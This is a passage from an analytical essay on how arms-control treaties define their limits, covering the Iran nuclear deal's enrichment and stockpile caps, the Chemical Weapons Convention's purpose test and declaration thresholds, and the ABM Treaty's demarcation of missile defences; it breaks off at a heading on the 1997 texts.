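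The arithmetic above shows why the deal needed a set of limits. Producing one significant quantity, 25 kilograms of uranium-235 at 90 per cent, takes about 5,360 units of work. The deal let Iran keep 300 kilograms of uranium hexafluoride, the gaseous compound that centrifuges use, which contains about 203 kilograms of uranium. At 3.67 per cent, this stock holds about 7.4 kilograms of uranium-235, and 18 per cent of the necessary work has already been done. The last column of the table shows the effect of dropping one limit at a time and keeping the rest, if the permitted machines could do the other 82 per cent in exactly twelve months.

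| Limit | What Iran accepted | Breakout time without it |
|---|---|---|
| Level | Nothing above 3.67% for 15 years | About seven weeks with the same stock at 20%; 11 days at 60% |
| Stockpile | 300 kg of uranium hexafluoride for 15 years | About six months with ample 3.67% material |
| Machines | 5,060 of the oldest type enriching for 10 years, from about 19,000 installed | About three months with the old number |
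| Sites | Enrichment only at Natanz for 15 years | Unchanged, but with more places to inspect |
| Research | Restricted testing of newer machines for about a decade | About ten weeks if each machine did five times the work |

The limit on sites did more to help inspectors detect violations than to slow enrichment. Fordow, Iran's second enrichment plant, lies inside a mountain, where it is harder to attack. Because only one site could lawfully enrich uranium, any centrifuge enriching it elsewhere was a breach, whatever level it reached, so an inspector who found one did not need to take a sample. The limit on research supported the limit on machines, which would have restricted Iran little if it could have replaced each old centrifuge with a much better one. Other clauses required monitoring of the supply of uranium ore and centrifuge parts, restricted plutonium work, and banned some research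 useful for designing a weapon.

The deal's opponents objected that most of these limits would expire, after which Iran could lawfully build a large enrichment industry with short breakout times. Supporters replied that the heavier inspections would outlast many of the limits and that no better terms were available. The arithmetic partly supports the critics, because the one-year breakout time would have shrunk once the caps on centrifuges and research expired, even if Iran had kept to 3.67 per cent.

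### What happened after 2018

President Trump took the United States out of the deal in May 2018, while the IAEA was still reporting that Iran kept to the main limits. Iran began exceeding them about a year later. It passed the stockpile limit and the 3.67 per cent enrichment ceiling in July 2019, resumed enrichment at Fordow that November, and reached 20 per cent in January 2021 and 60 per cent that April. In February 2021 it also stopped applying the Additional Protocol, and the IAEA lost access to the workshops that make centrifuges. Because the deal had several limits, other governments could see how far Iran had moved at each stage, but they did not agree on a response that stopped it. In early 2023 Colin Kahl, a senior Pentagon official, said Iran could make enough material for one bomb in about twelve days.

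The last detailed account of Iran's stock is for 13 June 2025, the day Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), a June report to its board, estimates the total at 9,874.9 kilograms of enriched uranium. Of this, 440.9 kilograms was enriched up to 60 per cent, 184.1 kilograms up to 20 per cent, 6,024.4 kilograms up to 5 per cent and 2,391.1 kilograms up to 2 per cent. The remaining 834.4 kilograms was in other chemical forms.

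The 60 per cent material made up less than a twentieth of the stockpile's weight. It contained about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, or between ten and eleven significant quantities. This fits the estimate of up to ten bombs that Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, gave in an interview reported in Castanet's *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile*. But the much larger batch enriched to up to 5 per cent may have held even more uranium-235, which a deal that removed only the 60 per cent material would leave behind.

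The United States bombed three Iranian nuclear sites on 22 June 2025, and the IAEA withdrew its inspectors by the end of the month. Some returned to undamaged sites after an agreement in Cairo that September, but Iran ended the agreement in November. The American and Israeli attacks of 28 February 2026 stopped inspections again, and inspectors have since returned only to the Bushehr power station. According to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*, Iranian officials said in 2025 that enrichment had stopped because of the damage, but the stock of uranium enriched to 60 per cent had probably survived.

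A short-lived agreement covered that stock. AP's *US officials say Iran deal calls for diluting uranium at minimum* (2026) described a draft memorandum under which Iran would at least dilute its enriched uranium. Tabnak's *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026), an abridged Persian text of the IAEA's November report, states that Trump and President Masoud Pezeshkian signed the memorandum on 17 June, leaving the details to a final agreement, and that Trump declared it over on 8 July. Even if Iran had completed the dilution, a limit on quantity would still have been necessary, because mixing the 60 per cent material down to 3.67 per cent would produce eight or nine tonnes of reactor-grade uranium, around forty times what the 2015 deal allowed.

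On 9 September the IAEA's board voted to report Iran to the Security Council. The Times of Israel's *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity* says this was the first time in twenty years. In its November report, the IAEA repeated that it could not verify where the uranium was and expressed growing concern about an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared in 2025. Inspectors were due at the plant on the day the bombing began and still do not know its exact location.

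Grossi told the board on 18 November that the agency had lost continuous knowledge of the stock about 18 months earlier, as Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين* reported. A month before, he had said he saw no sign that Iran was repairing the bombed plants. Iran's deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, ruled out access to those plants until the war ends for good and Washington meets Iran's conditions. The next day the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Tehran of "stonewalling", according to Murphy's (2026) *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*.

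The strikes probably removed most of Iran's capacity to enrich, which lengthens breakout time, but they also ended the measurements that made estimates of breakout time useful. If the 60 per cent stock survived, 97.5 per cent of the work needed to enrich it to weapons grade has already been done, so even a small plant would matter. Nobody outside Iran can say how long a breach would go unnoticed.

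### Threshold states

American officials have called Iran a "threshold state", and Secretary of State Marco Rubio tied the label to enrichment at 60 per cent. Levite and Dalton argue that enrichment level alone is not enough to define the term. They define a threshold state as one that could acquire at least one nuclear explosive device within roughly three to six months of deciding to. That requires progress on the explosive package, delivery and military planning as well as on fissile material. A state with plenty of 60 per cent uranium but no weapon design could be further from a usable bomb than one with a finished design and little uranium.

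Levite and Dalton distinguish this position from two milder ones, hedging and latency. A hedging state deliberately builds up a weapons option but stays further from completing it. Latency is capability that a country accumulates through peaceful or other military work without planning to build a bomb. Japan could probably build a weapon within months, but they find little public evidence that it has an active plan to do so. India was at the threshold before its 1974 test. They consider a state past the threshold once it has made the cores and other components, even if it has not assembled them.

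This definition is more useful to analysts than it would be in a treaty because it depends partly on intent. That brings back the difficulty with purpose tests, and two states with identical stocks and machines could be classified differently. Levite and Dalton themselves think a ban on threshold status would be politically, legally and technically infeasible. They would rather make states near the threshold accept more transparency and face greater consequences for being there. The question also arises outside Iran. Many South Korean politicians now openly call for nuclear latency, and Poland's president has said his country's security strategy should rest on "nuclear potential".

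### Zero enrichment or a low cap

Since 2025 Washington and Tehran have argued mostly about whether the limit on enrichment should be zero. Deccan Herald's *Iran Nuclear Talks* quotes Trump's envoy Steve Witkoff as saying in May 2025, "We cannot allow even 1% of an enrichment capability." In February 2026 American negotiators wanted Iran to dismantle its three main nuclear sites and hand over its enriched uranium, with no end dates.

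Supporters of a zero limit argue that enriching uranium even to low levels does much of the work of reaching weapons grade, and that a total ban is easy to check and gives long warning of a move towards a weapon. A lawful programme could also supply a secret site with trained staff and parts. Iran has little civil need for enrichment, since its one working nuclear power station runs on Russian fuel. The United Arab Emirates has renounced enrichment and still operates power reactors.

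Iran claims a right to enrich uranium under the NPT. Its foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, told a forum in Tehran that the insistence on enrichment was "rooted in a desire for independence and dignity", according to The National's *Araghchi insists Iran's right to nuclear enrichment is non-negotiable* (2026). He asked for talks that accept enrichment in Iran while building trust that it will stay peaceful. Deccan Herald found that even experts who want Washington to accommodate this claim think it is legally wrong, and that they favor accommodation for practical reasons. Kelsey Davenport of the Arms Control Association said there would be no deal if Trump insisted on zero enrichment. Allowing a plant also brings inspectors into the country, and before June 2025 the IAEA was inspecting Iranian facilities almost daily.

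One reported compromise would have set a very low cap of 1.5 per cent. i24NEWS's *Iran to propose to US a temporary halt to uranium enrichment*, citing *The New York Times*, reports that in February 2026 Iranian officials described a plan to suspend most nuclear activity for three to five years, join a regional enrichment consortium, and afterwards enrich only to that level for medical research. The plan would mainly have let Iran say that it still enriches, since uranium at 1.5 per cent has no obvious civil purpose. Power stations like Bushehr use fuel of 3 to 5 per cent, and the Tehran research reactor, which irradiates material for medical isotopes, runs on 20 per cent fuel.

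Lowering the cap to 1.5 per cent would improve security somewhat. Enriching uranium to 1.5 per cent takes 29 per cent of the work needed to reach 90 per cent, while enriching it to 3.67 per cent takes 59 per cent. The hypothetical plant would therefore need nearly nine months to break out instead of five. But a plant half the size would need nearly ten months even under the old 3.67 per cent cap. The number of machines matters at least as much as the percentage, although the percentage gets most of the public attention.

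By October it was unclear whether the United States still insisted on zero enrichment. Vice President JD Vance spoke of "meaningful" cuts, which Al-Monitor's *US enrichment stance unclear as Vance urges 'meaningful' Iran cuts* (2026) reports may have meant either a final settlement or preliminary steps to end the war. The secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council has repeated that the enriched uranium will not leave the country, according to RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country*. The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* reports that Trump suggested on 12 November that he might not need a deal.

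### Reactor fuel just below 20 per cent

The nuclear industry is also putting pressure on the 20 per cent line. Many designers of small reactors want high-assay low-enriched uranium (HALEU), which contains between 10 and 20 per cent uranium-235. Most prefer 19.75 per cent because higher enrichment makes a compact reactor easier to design, but uranium at 20 per cent or above counts as highly enriched. Research reactors used such fuel in small amounts, whereas the new designs need hundreds or thousands of kilograms each. The US government is helping to pay for more than ten of them.

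Kemp and colleagues, including Richard Garwin, who had worked on the first hydrogen bomb, argued that this removes the condition that once made 20 per cent acceptable. They estimated that uranium enriched above about 12 per cent could make a practical weapon, and that a bomb made from several hundred kilograms to a tonne of 19.75 per cent fuel could match or exceed the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. A single reactor might contain that much. They recommended capping the enrichment of power-reactor fuel at 10 to 12 per cent, or guarding larger quantities of HALEU as strictly as bomb material. They warned that otherwise countries with such fuel could be "only days away from a bomb".

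The case for a lower threshold assumes that someone would use the fuel in a weapon without enriching it further. A lower threshold would protect less against further enrichment than against this direct use, because enriching uranium to 10 per cent already takes 81 per cent of the work needed to reach 90 per cent, compared with 89 per cent at the present threshold. The warning of "days" also assumes that the government has a weapon design ready and can quickly turn the fuel into metal. The weapons laboratories' studies are secret, so the estimates come from a simple formula and open data, and outsiders can't settle the technical question.

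Cosgrove and Read (2024), in *On the practicalities of producing a nuclear weapon using high-assay low-enriched uranium*, found the argument unconvincing in several respects. They want the limit set by weighing a technology's benefits against its risks, and they consider the cost of a lower limit "real and meaningful". Kemp and colleagues also say their proposal balances risks and benefits, but they expect only modest economic harm to many designs. The two sides therefore disagree less about how to choose a limit than about what a lower one would cost and how usable the fuel is in a weapon. The American Nuclear Society (2024) also raised concerns about Kemp and colleagues' article in an open letter to *Science*.

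Others think the form of the fuel matters more than its enrichment. Some reactors use uranium in tiny coated particles, packed into balls called pebbles. *Reducing Proliferation Risks with High-Assay Low-Enriched Uranium Fuels* calculates that a thief would need about 150,000 pebbles, roughly two years' supply for such a reactor, to collect the 1,000 kilograms in question. This is a good argument against fears of terrorism but a weaker one against fears of governments, which would own the pebbles and could take their time. Extracting the uranium would still take governments some effort, and might give inspectors a chance to notice.

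Jill Hruby, then head of the National Nuclear Security Administration, the US agency responsible for nuclear weapons, replied in January 2025. IPFM's *NNSA to ask for risk assessment of weapons usability* (2025) reports that she said the agency was finalising plans to commission a study from the National Academies, and that reactor type and the fuel's enrichment level, quantity and form were important factors. Lyman's *Development of a Category I Quantity for High-Assay Low-Enriched Uranium* (2025) proposes an amount of HALEU above which the strictest security rules would apply. That would restore something like the commission's 1954 condition, under which uranium enriched to between 10 and 20 per cent was acceptable for export only in small amounts.

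## Combining purpose, lists and quantities in the Chemical Weapons Convention

Inspectors can measure how close a sample of uranium is to weapons grade, but no equivalent measurement exists for chemicals. Chlorine disinfects drinking water, and armies used it to kill soldiers in the First World War. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, therefore uses a broad test of purpose to define what a state may not have, and separate lists and quantities to define what it must declare and which plants it must open to inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague.

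### The general purpose criterion

Article II defines a toxic chemical as any chemical that can cause "death, temporary incapacitation or permanent harm to humans or animals" through its action on life processes. This definition covers chlorine, insecticides and many medicines. Any toxic chemical, or ingredient for making one, counts as a chemical weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose and its type and quantity fit that purpose.

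This is the general purpose criterion, which the Biological Weapons Convention had already applied to microbes. The chemical treaty lists four kinds of permitted purpose:

- peaceful work such as industry, farming, research and medicine;
- protection against toxic chemicals and chemical weapons;
- military uses that do not rely on toxicity as a method of warfare, such as burning a poisonous rocket fuel;
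- law enforcement, including domestic riot control.

A waterworks with a month's supply of chlorine passes both parts of the test, purpose and quantity. If it held fifty years' supply, its stated purpose would still be lawful, but the quantity would be too large for that purpose. The OPCW's *What is a Chemical Weapon?* calls the requirement that quantity fit purpose the "principle of consistency".

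The definition also covers munitions "specifically designed" to release toxic chemicals, and it applies to the parts of a weapon "together or separately". A state therefore can't escape the ban by storing its bombs in one place and the chemicals in another. In August 2026 the OPCW verified the destruction of 42 empty Syrian aerial bombs, according to Defence24's *Assad’s chemical legacy*. The convention still classed these bombs as chemical weapons even though they contained no chemicals.

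### What the schedules are for

Three lists, called schedules, name particular chemicals and families of chemicals. They only identify chemicals for declaration and inspection. The annex that contains them states that they "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons" (OPCW, 2019).

The criteria for each list weigh a chemical's danger against its civil use. *Annexure on Chemicals*, from India's national authority for the convention (NACWC), reproduces them. Schedule 1 is for chemicals, such as the nerve agent sarin, that have a history as weapons or a high potential to become them, and that have little or no lawful use. Schedule 2 chemicals pose a significant risk, and industry does not make them in large commercial quantities. Schedule 3 chemicals may also have served as weapons, but industry may make them in bulk. Phosgene caused most of the gas deaths of the First World War, but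 it is in Schedule 3 because plastics manufacturers need it.

A chemical missing from all three schedules can still be a prohibited weapon. The nerve agent used in Salisbury, England, in 2018 was not listed at the time, but the attack was still unlawful. The parties agreed to add the agent's family in 2019. Britain alleges another case involving an unlisted chemical. The Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *National Statement of the United Kingdom at the OPCW 113th Executive Council* says that Russia "highly likely" killed the opposition leader Alexei Navalny in 2024 with epibatidine. Russia denies it. Epibatidine is a toxin first found in frogs, and the only toxins named in Schedule 1 are ricin and saxitoxin.

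### The thresholds

The convention's Verification Annex sets the quantities, and the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, a government site, reproduces the text. *Verification Annex, Part VI* covers Schedule 1, *Verification Annex, Part VII* covers Schedule 2, *Verification Annex, Part VIII* covers Schedule 3, and *Verification Annex, Part IX* covers organic chemicals (broadly, carbon compounds) that are not on any schedule.

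| Chemical | Declaration above | Routine inspection above | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | All production, except research and medical laboratories making under 100 g a year | Every declared facility | A separate national ceiling of 1 tonne applies |
| Schedule 2A, marked with an asterisk | 1 kg | 10 kg | A plant's yearly production, processing or consumption |
| Other Schedule 2A | 100 kg | 1 tonne | The same |
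| Schedule 2B | 1 tonne | 10 tonnes | The same |
| Schedule 3 | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes | Yearly production: one plant's for declaration, the site's total for inspection |
| Unscheduled organic chemical containing phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes | One plant's yearly production of one such chemical |
| All unscheduled organic chemicals | 200 tonnes | 200 tonnes | The whole site's yearly production |

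The Schedule 1 ceiling is the only figure here that limits how much a state may have. A party may hold no more than a tonne of these chemicals in total at any time, and may acquire no more than a tonne in any year. It may use them only for research, medicine, pharmaceuticals or protection, and only in amounts it can justify for those purposes, so it is not automatically entitled to a full tonne. A tonne of nerve agent could kill a great many people, but it is a small military quantity compared with the roughly 1,300 tonnes of chemical agents that Syria declared in 2013.

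Most production of Schedule 1 chemicals must take place at a single small facility in each country. The annex caps the size of the facility's reaction vessels and forbids production lines set up to run continuously. An inspector can check both by looking at the equipment, without relying on the operator's records.

The other figures determine how much a state must report and which plants inspectors may visit. For Schedule 2 chemicals, the threshold for declaring a plant is a tenth of the threshold for inspecting it, according to UK government guidance (2025). A declaration requires some paperwork from a company, while an inspection brings foreign officials into a plant that may have trade secrets. With the lower threshold for declarations, other governments learn about many more plants than the OPCW could afford to visit.

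Each threshold also needs rules against easy evasion. A Schedule 2 plant must be declared if it exceeded the threshold in any of the past three years or expects to in the next, so its owner cannot avoid declaring it by pausing production for a year. Mixtures with a low concentration of a scheduled chemical are generally exempt, unless someone could easily recover enough of it to pose a risk.

For factories, the convention partly replaces the test of intent with a test of whether a chemical has substantial lawful uses. It prohibits plants designed, built or used to make Schedule 1 chemicals for weapons, or to make any other chemical that could serve in weapons and has no lawful use above one tonne a year. The second rule doesn't cover a chlorine works, because lawful demand for chlorine is far above that threshold. The convention exempts permitted small-scale production and unavoidable by-products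 that make up no more than 3 per cent of the output.

### Two invented plants

Suppose a country has two chemical plants, each alone on its site. The first makes 35 tonnes a year of a phosphorus compound that isn't on any of the Convention's schedules. The second makes 180 tonnes a year of an ordinary solvent, also an organic chemical.

The phosphorus plant is over the 30-tonne level, so the government must declare its name, owner, location and main activities, and report its output as "under 200 tonnes". The OPCW cannot routinely inspect the plant on that basis until its output passes 200 tonnes. The solvent plant makes five times as much but doesn't appear in the declaration.

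The difference roughly reflects risk. Many nerve agents contain phosphorus and mustard gas contains sulfur, so a plant that handles compounds of these elements is more likely to have equipment and staff a weapons programme could use. But most phosphorus compounds are useless as weapons, and a solvent plant may be just as easy to adapt to weapons production. According to UK government guidance (2016), the convention covers plants making unscheduled organic chemicals because of their "versatile production capabilities". Quantity and chemical formula are imperfect measures of versatility, but a company can find both in its own records.

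The result also depends on how the owner organizes production. If both plants stood on one site, their combined output would be 215 tonnes, and the whole site would be open to routine inspection. The rule for unscheduled chemicals is based on the previous year's output, not capacity, so a plant able to make 2,000 tonnes a year could run for a month and stay off the list.

Even sites above the inspection level can expect few visits. For Schedule 3 and unscheduled chemicals combined, the most inspections one country can receive in a year is

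3 + 5% of its declared sites, or 20, whichever is lower

A country with 100 such sites can receive at most eight inspections a year, so the average site would wait at least 12.5 years between visits. With 1,000 sites, the limit is 20 inspections a year and the average wait is at least 50 years. The OPCW chooses sites partly at random and must give five days' notice. Visits normally last no more than 24 hours, whereas Schedule 2 inspections can last four days and require two days' notice.

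Fifty years is too long for routine inspection to deter much by itself. The low cap can be defended on the grounds that nearly all these sites do only permitted work and their owners would resist frequent visits. Any party can also request a challenge inspection at any location in another party's territory, including the undeclared solvent plant. But no party used that right in the convention's first 25 years, which leaves a large gap in verification in practice.

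### The law-enforcement exception

The convention defines a riot control agent as a chemical not listed in its schedules that quickly produces irritation or disabling effects, which disappear soon after exposure ends. CS, the common tear gas, is one. Parties must declare which agents they hold for riot control. Police may use these agents, but Article I forbids their use "as a method of warfare", so whether it is lawful to use the same canister depends on the purpose.

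The exception covers law enforcement "including" riot control, which suggests that police might be allowed to use other toxic chemicals too. In October 2002 Russian forces pumped an aerosol of fentanyl-type drugs into a Moscow theatre where Chechen militants held more than 800 hostages, and the drugs killed more than 120 of them. Russia argued in 2018 that the convention did not regulate the use of such aerosols for law enforcement.

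In December 2021 the parties adopted the OPCW's *Understanding Regarding the Aerosolised Use of Central Nervous System-Acting Chemicals* (2021), which declares this use inconsistent with law enforcement as a permitted purpose. It relies on the OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board, which had explained that these drugs are not riot control agents because their effects usually go beyond temporary irritation. As aerosols they can have a very low safety margin, because the drug spreads unevenly, people react to it differently, and police need it to work fast. The vote was 85 to 10, according to the US State Department (Lokmat Times, *Nations vote 85-10 for ban on developing Aerosol nerve agents*, 2021).

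Russia voted against the decision. Its envoy, Alexander Shulgin, complained that it did not name the chemicals it covered and that about 10,000 such substances have uses in farming, medicine and other fields, TASS reported. The decision rules out only one way of using them for one purpose and leaves other permitted purposes alone, so hospitals can still inject anaesthetics. Shulgin's objection would be serious if the decision banned the substances themselves. The decision's weakness is that a state can still hold large amounts of the same drugs for medicine, so an inspector would learn less from finding the drugs than from finding a device to spray them over a crowd.

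Allegations about tear gas now centre on Ukraine. *Dozens of countries call on Russia to halt alleged use*, a Reuters article in The Straits Times, reports that Ukraine had documented more than 14,000 Russian uses of munitions containing riot control agents and other toxic chemicals since 2022. Ukraine said that in September 2024 a Russian drone dropped a tear gas grenade into an occupied trench. OPCW-approved laboratories found CS tear gas in samples from the scene. On 25 November 2026, 34 countries and the European Union called on Russia to stop. Western intelligence services had concluded that Russian troops used the gas to drive soldiers into the open and shoot them.

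The overall count comes from Ukraine, and outside laboratories have examined only a small part of the evidence. By March 2026, three OPCW missions had confirmed riot control agents in samples that Ukraine supplied, according to LB.ua's *Росія понад 125 тисячі разів застосовувала боєприпаси з хімічними речовинами* (2026). CS found in a front-line trench is hard to explain as policing, so the remaining dispute is mostly over who used it, which laboratory tests cannot show.

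Russia's envoy, Vladimir Tarabrin, called the accusations "absolutely groundless" and accused Ukraine of using riot control agents and chloropicrin, according to TASS's *Russia says OPCW smear campaign against it has no basis*. Chloropicrin is a choking agent on Schedule 3, so it can't qualify as a riot control agent. Britain wants the OPCW to identify those responsible, according to the Department for Energy Security & Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*, which also says OPCW staff found that Ukraine's investigative methods met their own standard.

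### Chlorine in Syria

Syria joined the convention in September 2013, weeks after a sarin attack on Eastern Ghouta, near Damascus. It gave up its declared chemical agents, and other countries helped destroy them. Syria did not have to declare industrial stocks of chlorine. No schedule lists chlorine, and the rules for unscheduled organic chemicals don't cover it because it contains no carbon.

By January 2026 the OPCW's Investigation and Identification Team had attributed four chlorine attacks and two sarin attacks to Syrian government forces, and one sulfur mustard attack to the Islamic State group. According to the team's first report, quoted in Al-Bab (2020), a chlorine cylinder broke through the roof of a hospital at Ltamenah in March 2017 and affected at least 30 people. The OPCW (2023) found that two cylinders dropped on apartment buildings in Douma in April 2018 killed 43 people the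 team could name.

The convention covered these attacks without amendment because using the chlorine to poison people made it a chemical weapon. The Algemeiner's *Syrian Air Force May Have Dropped Chlorine Bomb on Town*, a news report on another of the cases, says that chlorine itself is not banned but that the use of "any chemical substance in armed conflict" is. That description of the ban is too broad, since armies may use fuel and explosives.

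The team's fifth report, by the OPCW (2026), shows how investigators established this for an attack on Kafr Zeita on 1 October 2016, which injured 35 named people. They had the cylinder, an ordinary industrial gas container. A correction by the OPCW (2026) adds that such cylinders are "intended for multiple uses", so the container alone proved little. But photographs from the scene showed part of a metal cradle, which had steadied the cylinder as it fell and has no use at a waterworks.

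Experts matched the damage to a high-speed impact, ran more than 40,000 computer simulations of possible drops, and ruled out faked damage. Twenty-two witnesses described a helicopter. Flight records from Syria's new government show no matching flight, although experts told the team that the air force might well have left a chemical mission out of them. The team concluded that there were "reasonable grounds to believe" a Syrian military helicopter had dropped the cylinder. That standard is lower than a criminal court would require, and the team has no power to rule that a state broke the convention.

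These findings took years. An earlier OPCW mission, whose job was to establish what had happened, received the Kafr Zeita cylinder in April 2017. Almost five years later, the OPCW (2022) announced that the cylinder had been used as a weapon, and the finding on who was responsible came in January 2026. Syria began cooperating with the team only after Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024. The parties suspended some of Syria's rights under the convention in 2021 and had restored them by October 2026.

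Adding chlorine to a schedule would probably have given little warning of an attack. Waterworks and factories use so much of it that one or two missing cylinders would go unnoticed in the accounts, and a threshold low enough to reveal the loss would require ordinary water suppliers around the world to file declarations. For a chemical this common, the purpose test provides grounds to condemn an attack, but the lists and quantities do little to prevent one.

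The schedules also did not reveal some of Syria's more specialised weapons, because its government did not declare them. Defence24 reports that 19 of 26 questions about Syria's declaration are still open. In May 2026 OPCW experts found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets, and Syrian officials said the finds also included raw ingredients for sarin. Besides the 26 sites Syria declared, more than 100 others may have played a part in the programme, according to the United Nations' *Action Urgently Needed to Clarify, Eliminate Syria’s Chemical Weapons*. The OPCW plans to visit all of them.

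## Choosing an observable limit for missiles, missile defence and nuclear tests

Outsiders can judge the purpose of a missile more easily than that of a cylinder of chlorine. A government has to test a missile in flight before relying on it, and rivals can track the flight with radar and satellites. They can also photograph the missile's launcher and the factory that made it. Treaties on missiles, missile defences and nuclear tests can therefore define what they limit by a system's capability, by what its owner has tested it to do, or by its appearance and location.

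| Basis of the definition | Example | Evidence available to a rival | Usual weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it could do | Air defences with "capabilities to counter" long-range missiles | Estimates of speed, radar power and accuracy | Experts disagree about the estimates |
| What its owner has tested it to do | Interceptors "tested in an ABM mode" | Flight tests, seen from a distance | A party can avoid the revealing test |
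| How it looks or where it stands | The length of a missile stage, the site of a radar | Photographs and measurements | Lawful and banned items may look alike |

A limit on capability most closely addresses what the parties fear, but nobody can observe a capability directly. In missile defence, two governments tried to limit something they could observe instead.

### Missile defence under the 1972 treaty

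The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 limited the defences that the United States and the Soviet Union could build against each other's long-range nuclear missiles. Many officials believed that neither side would cap its missiles if the other could build defences against them. The treaty allowed each side two defended sites, reduced to one in 1974, with no more than 100 launchers and 100 interceptors at a site. It put no limit on the number of defences against aircraft or shorter-range missiles, although these also use radars, launchers and interceptors.

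Article II of the *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems*, reprinted by the Federation of American Scientists, defines an ABM system as one "to counter strategic ballistic missiles or their elements in flight trajectory". Interceptors and radars count if a party built and deployed them for that role, or if they are "of a type tested in an ABM mode". A party therefore could not exempt an interceptor tested in that mode from the limits by relabelling it as an anti-aircraft missile.

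The negotiators also worried that a party might gradually improve its anti-aircraft missiles until they could stop nuclear warheads. Article VI forbids the parties to give non-ABM missiles, launchers or radars "capabilities to counter" strategic missiles, and separately forbids testing them "in an ABM mode". The ban on capabilities applies even to a system that has never been tested against a long-range missile, but a rival has to infer what the system could do from its speed, radar and electronics. Tests are easier to verify because a rival can watch them. The treaty defines neither quoted phrase.

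When it signed the ABM Treaty, the United States published its own reading of when an interceptor counted as tested in an ABM mode. The target had to fly like a strategic missile, the test had to coincide with a test of ABM equipment at the same range, or the interceptor had to fly too high to be aimed at aircraft. John Foster, the Pentagon's head of research, told the Senate that other defences should stay below a target speed of 2 kilometres per second and an altitude of 40 kilometres. A test outside this "Foster box" was not automatically a violation, but American officials later used the box to decide which tests needed a legal review, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty Demarcation and Succession Agreements*.

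In 1978 the two governments agreed on a joint definition in the Standing Consultative Commission, which the treaty had set up for such questions. Their *Agreed Statement* covers an interceptor that has attacked a strategic missile, or a target flying like one, under the guidance of an ABM radar, whether or not it hit. It also covers any launch from an ABM launcher under such guidance. A radar doesn't fall under the definition merely because a strategic missile crossed its field of view, and radars for early warning or for tracking objects in space are exempt. The parties also promised not to test air defences and ABM equipment at the same time at a shared range, because an observer might not be able to tell which was doing what.

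The definition is partly circular, because an interceptor's status depends on whether an ABM radar guided it. It also assumed 1970s technology. If an interceptor could find its target without an ABM radar, the parties would have to discuss the matter again.

One rule in the treaty relied only on place and direction. Radars that warn of missile attack had to stand on the country's edge and face outward, because a radar deep inside could also guide interceptors. In 1983 American satellites found a large Soviet radar being built near Krasnoyarsk, in the middle of Siberia. The Soviet government said it was for tracking spacecraft, which the treaty allowed anywhere. But its location and orientation suited early warning, and only in 1989 did Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze admit that it broke the treaty. The Americans had to prove only that it was an early-warning radar in the wrong place,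 not what it could do.

### Where a strategic missile begins

By the early 1990s the more pressing uncertainty was which target missiles counted as "strategic". For missiles launched from land, the parties understood the word to mean a range of at least 5,500 kilometres, roughly the shortest distance between the two countries' mainlands. But submarines can sail closer before they fire, and the 1972 arms limits included a Soviet submarine missile, the SS-N-5, with a range of only 1,400 kilometres. By that standard, a defence against any missile with a range above 1,400 kilometres might fall under the ABM Treaty.

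Iraq's Scud attacks in the 1991 Gulf War made the question urgent. The United States wanted better theatre missile defences, which protect against missiles used within a region. Some regional missiles could now fly much further than 1,400 kilometres, such as China's CSS-2, which could reach 3,500 kilometres.

A missile's range depends mainly on its speed when its engines stop. If we ignore air resistance and treat the missile as starting at full speed from the ground, the lowest speed v that carries it a distance d is given by

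v² = 2gR × s / (1 + s)

where s = sin(d / 2R)

Here g is the acceleration due to gravity, R is the Earth's radius of 6,371 kilometres, and the angle is in radians.

| Range | Lowest speed | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 km | 3.0 km/s | |
| 1,400 km | 3.5 km/s | Soviet SS-N-5 |
| 3,500 km | 5.2 km/s | Chinese CSS-2 |
| 5,500 km | 6.1 km/s | Shortest land-based strategic missile |
| 10,000 km | 7.2 km/s | A typical intercontinental missile |

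Real speeds are somewhat lower, because the engines stop well above the ground. The Congressional Research Service gives about 5 kilometres per second for the CSS-2 and at least 7 for modern strategic missiles.

### Why each side wanted its numbers

When talks began in late 1993, the United States proposed to treat an interceptor as an ABM interceptor only if it had shown that it could destroy a target travelling faster than 5 kilometres per second. That threshold allowed defences against missiles like the CSS-2 and left a gap below the speed of strategic missiles. American officials accepted that advanced theatre defences might have some theoretical ability against strategic missiles, but they wanted the limits to apply only to demonstrated ability, presumably shown in tests.

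Russia wanted to limit the target's speed to 3 kilometres per second, which by the formula above corresponds to a range of about 1,000 kilometres. It also wanted to cap the interceptor's speed at 3 kilometres per second and to restrict the number and location of each side's theatre defences. Russian negotiators feared that the United States would place these systems where they could shoot down Russian strategic missiles, and they pointed out that a system might be able to do so even if nobody had tested it.

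Interceptor speed matters because a faster interceptor can protect a larger area. Suppose it has 200 seconds to reach its target. At 3 kilometres per second it can travel 600 kilometres, and at 4.5 it can travel 900, so the area within reach is 2.25 times as large. (A real interceptor also has to accelerate and climb.)

The choice of speed limit also determined which planned US interceptors would be allowed. The Army's THAAD, at about 2.8 kilometres per second, was slow enough to meet Russia's proposed cap, but two Navy designs, at between 4 and 4.8, were too fast. In 1994 the United States offered to accept a limit of 3 kilometres per second for land-based interceptors if it could test faster ones up to six times a year. The two countries could not agree on the speeds, and the new Republican majority in Congress objected to the talks. In 1995 the United States returned to limiting the target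 rather than the interceptor.

### The 1997 texts

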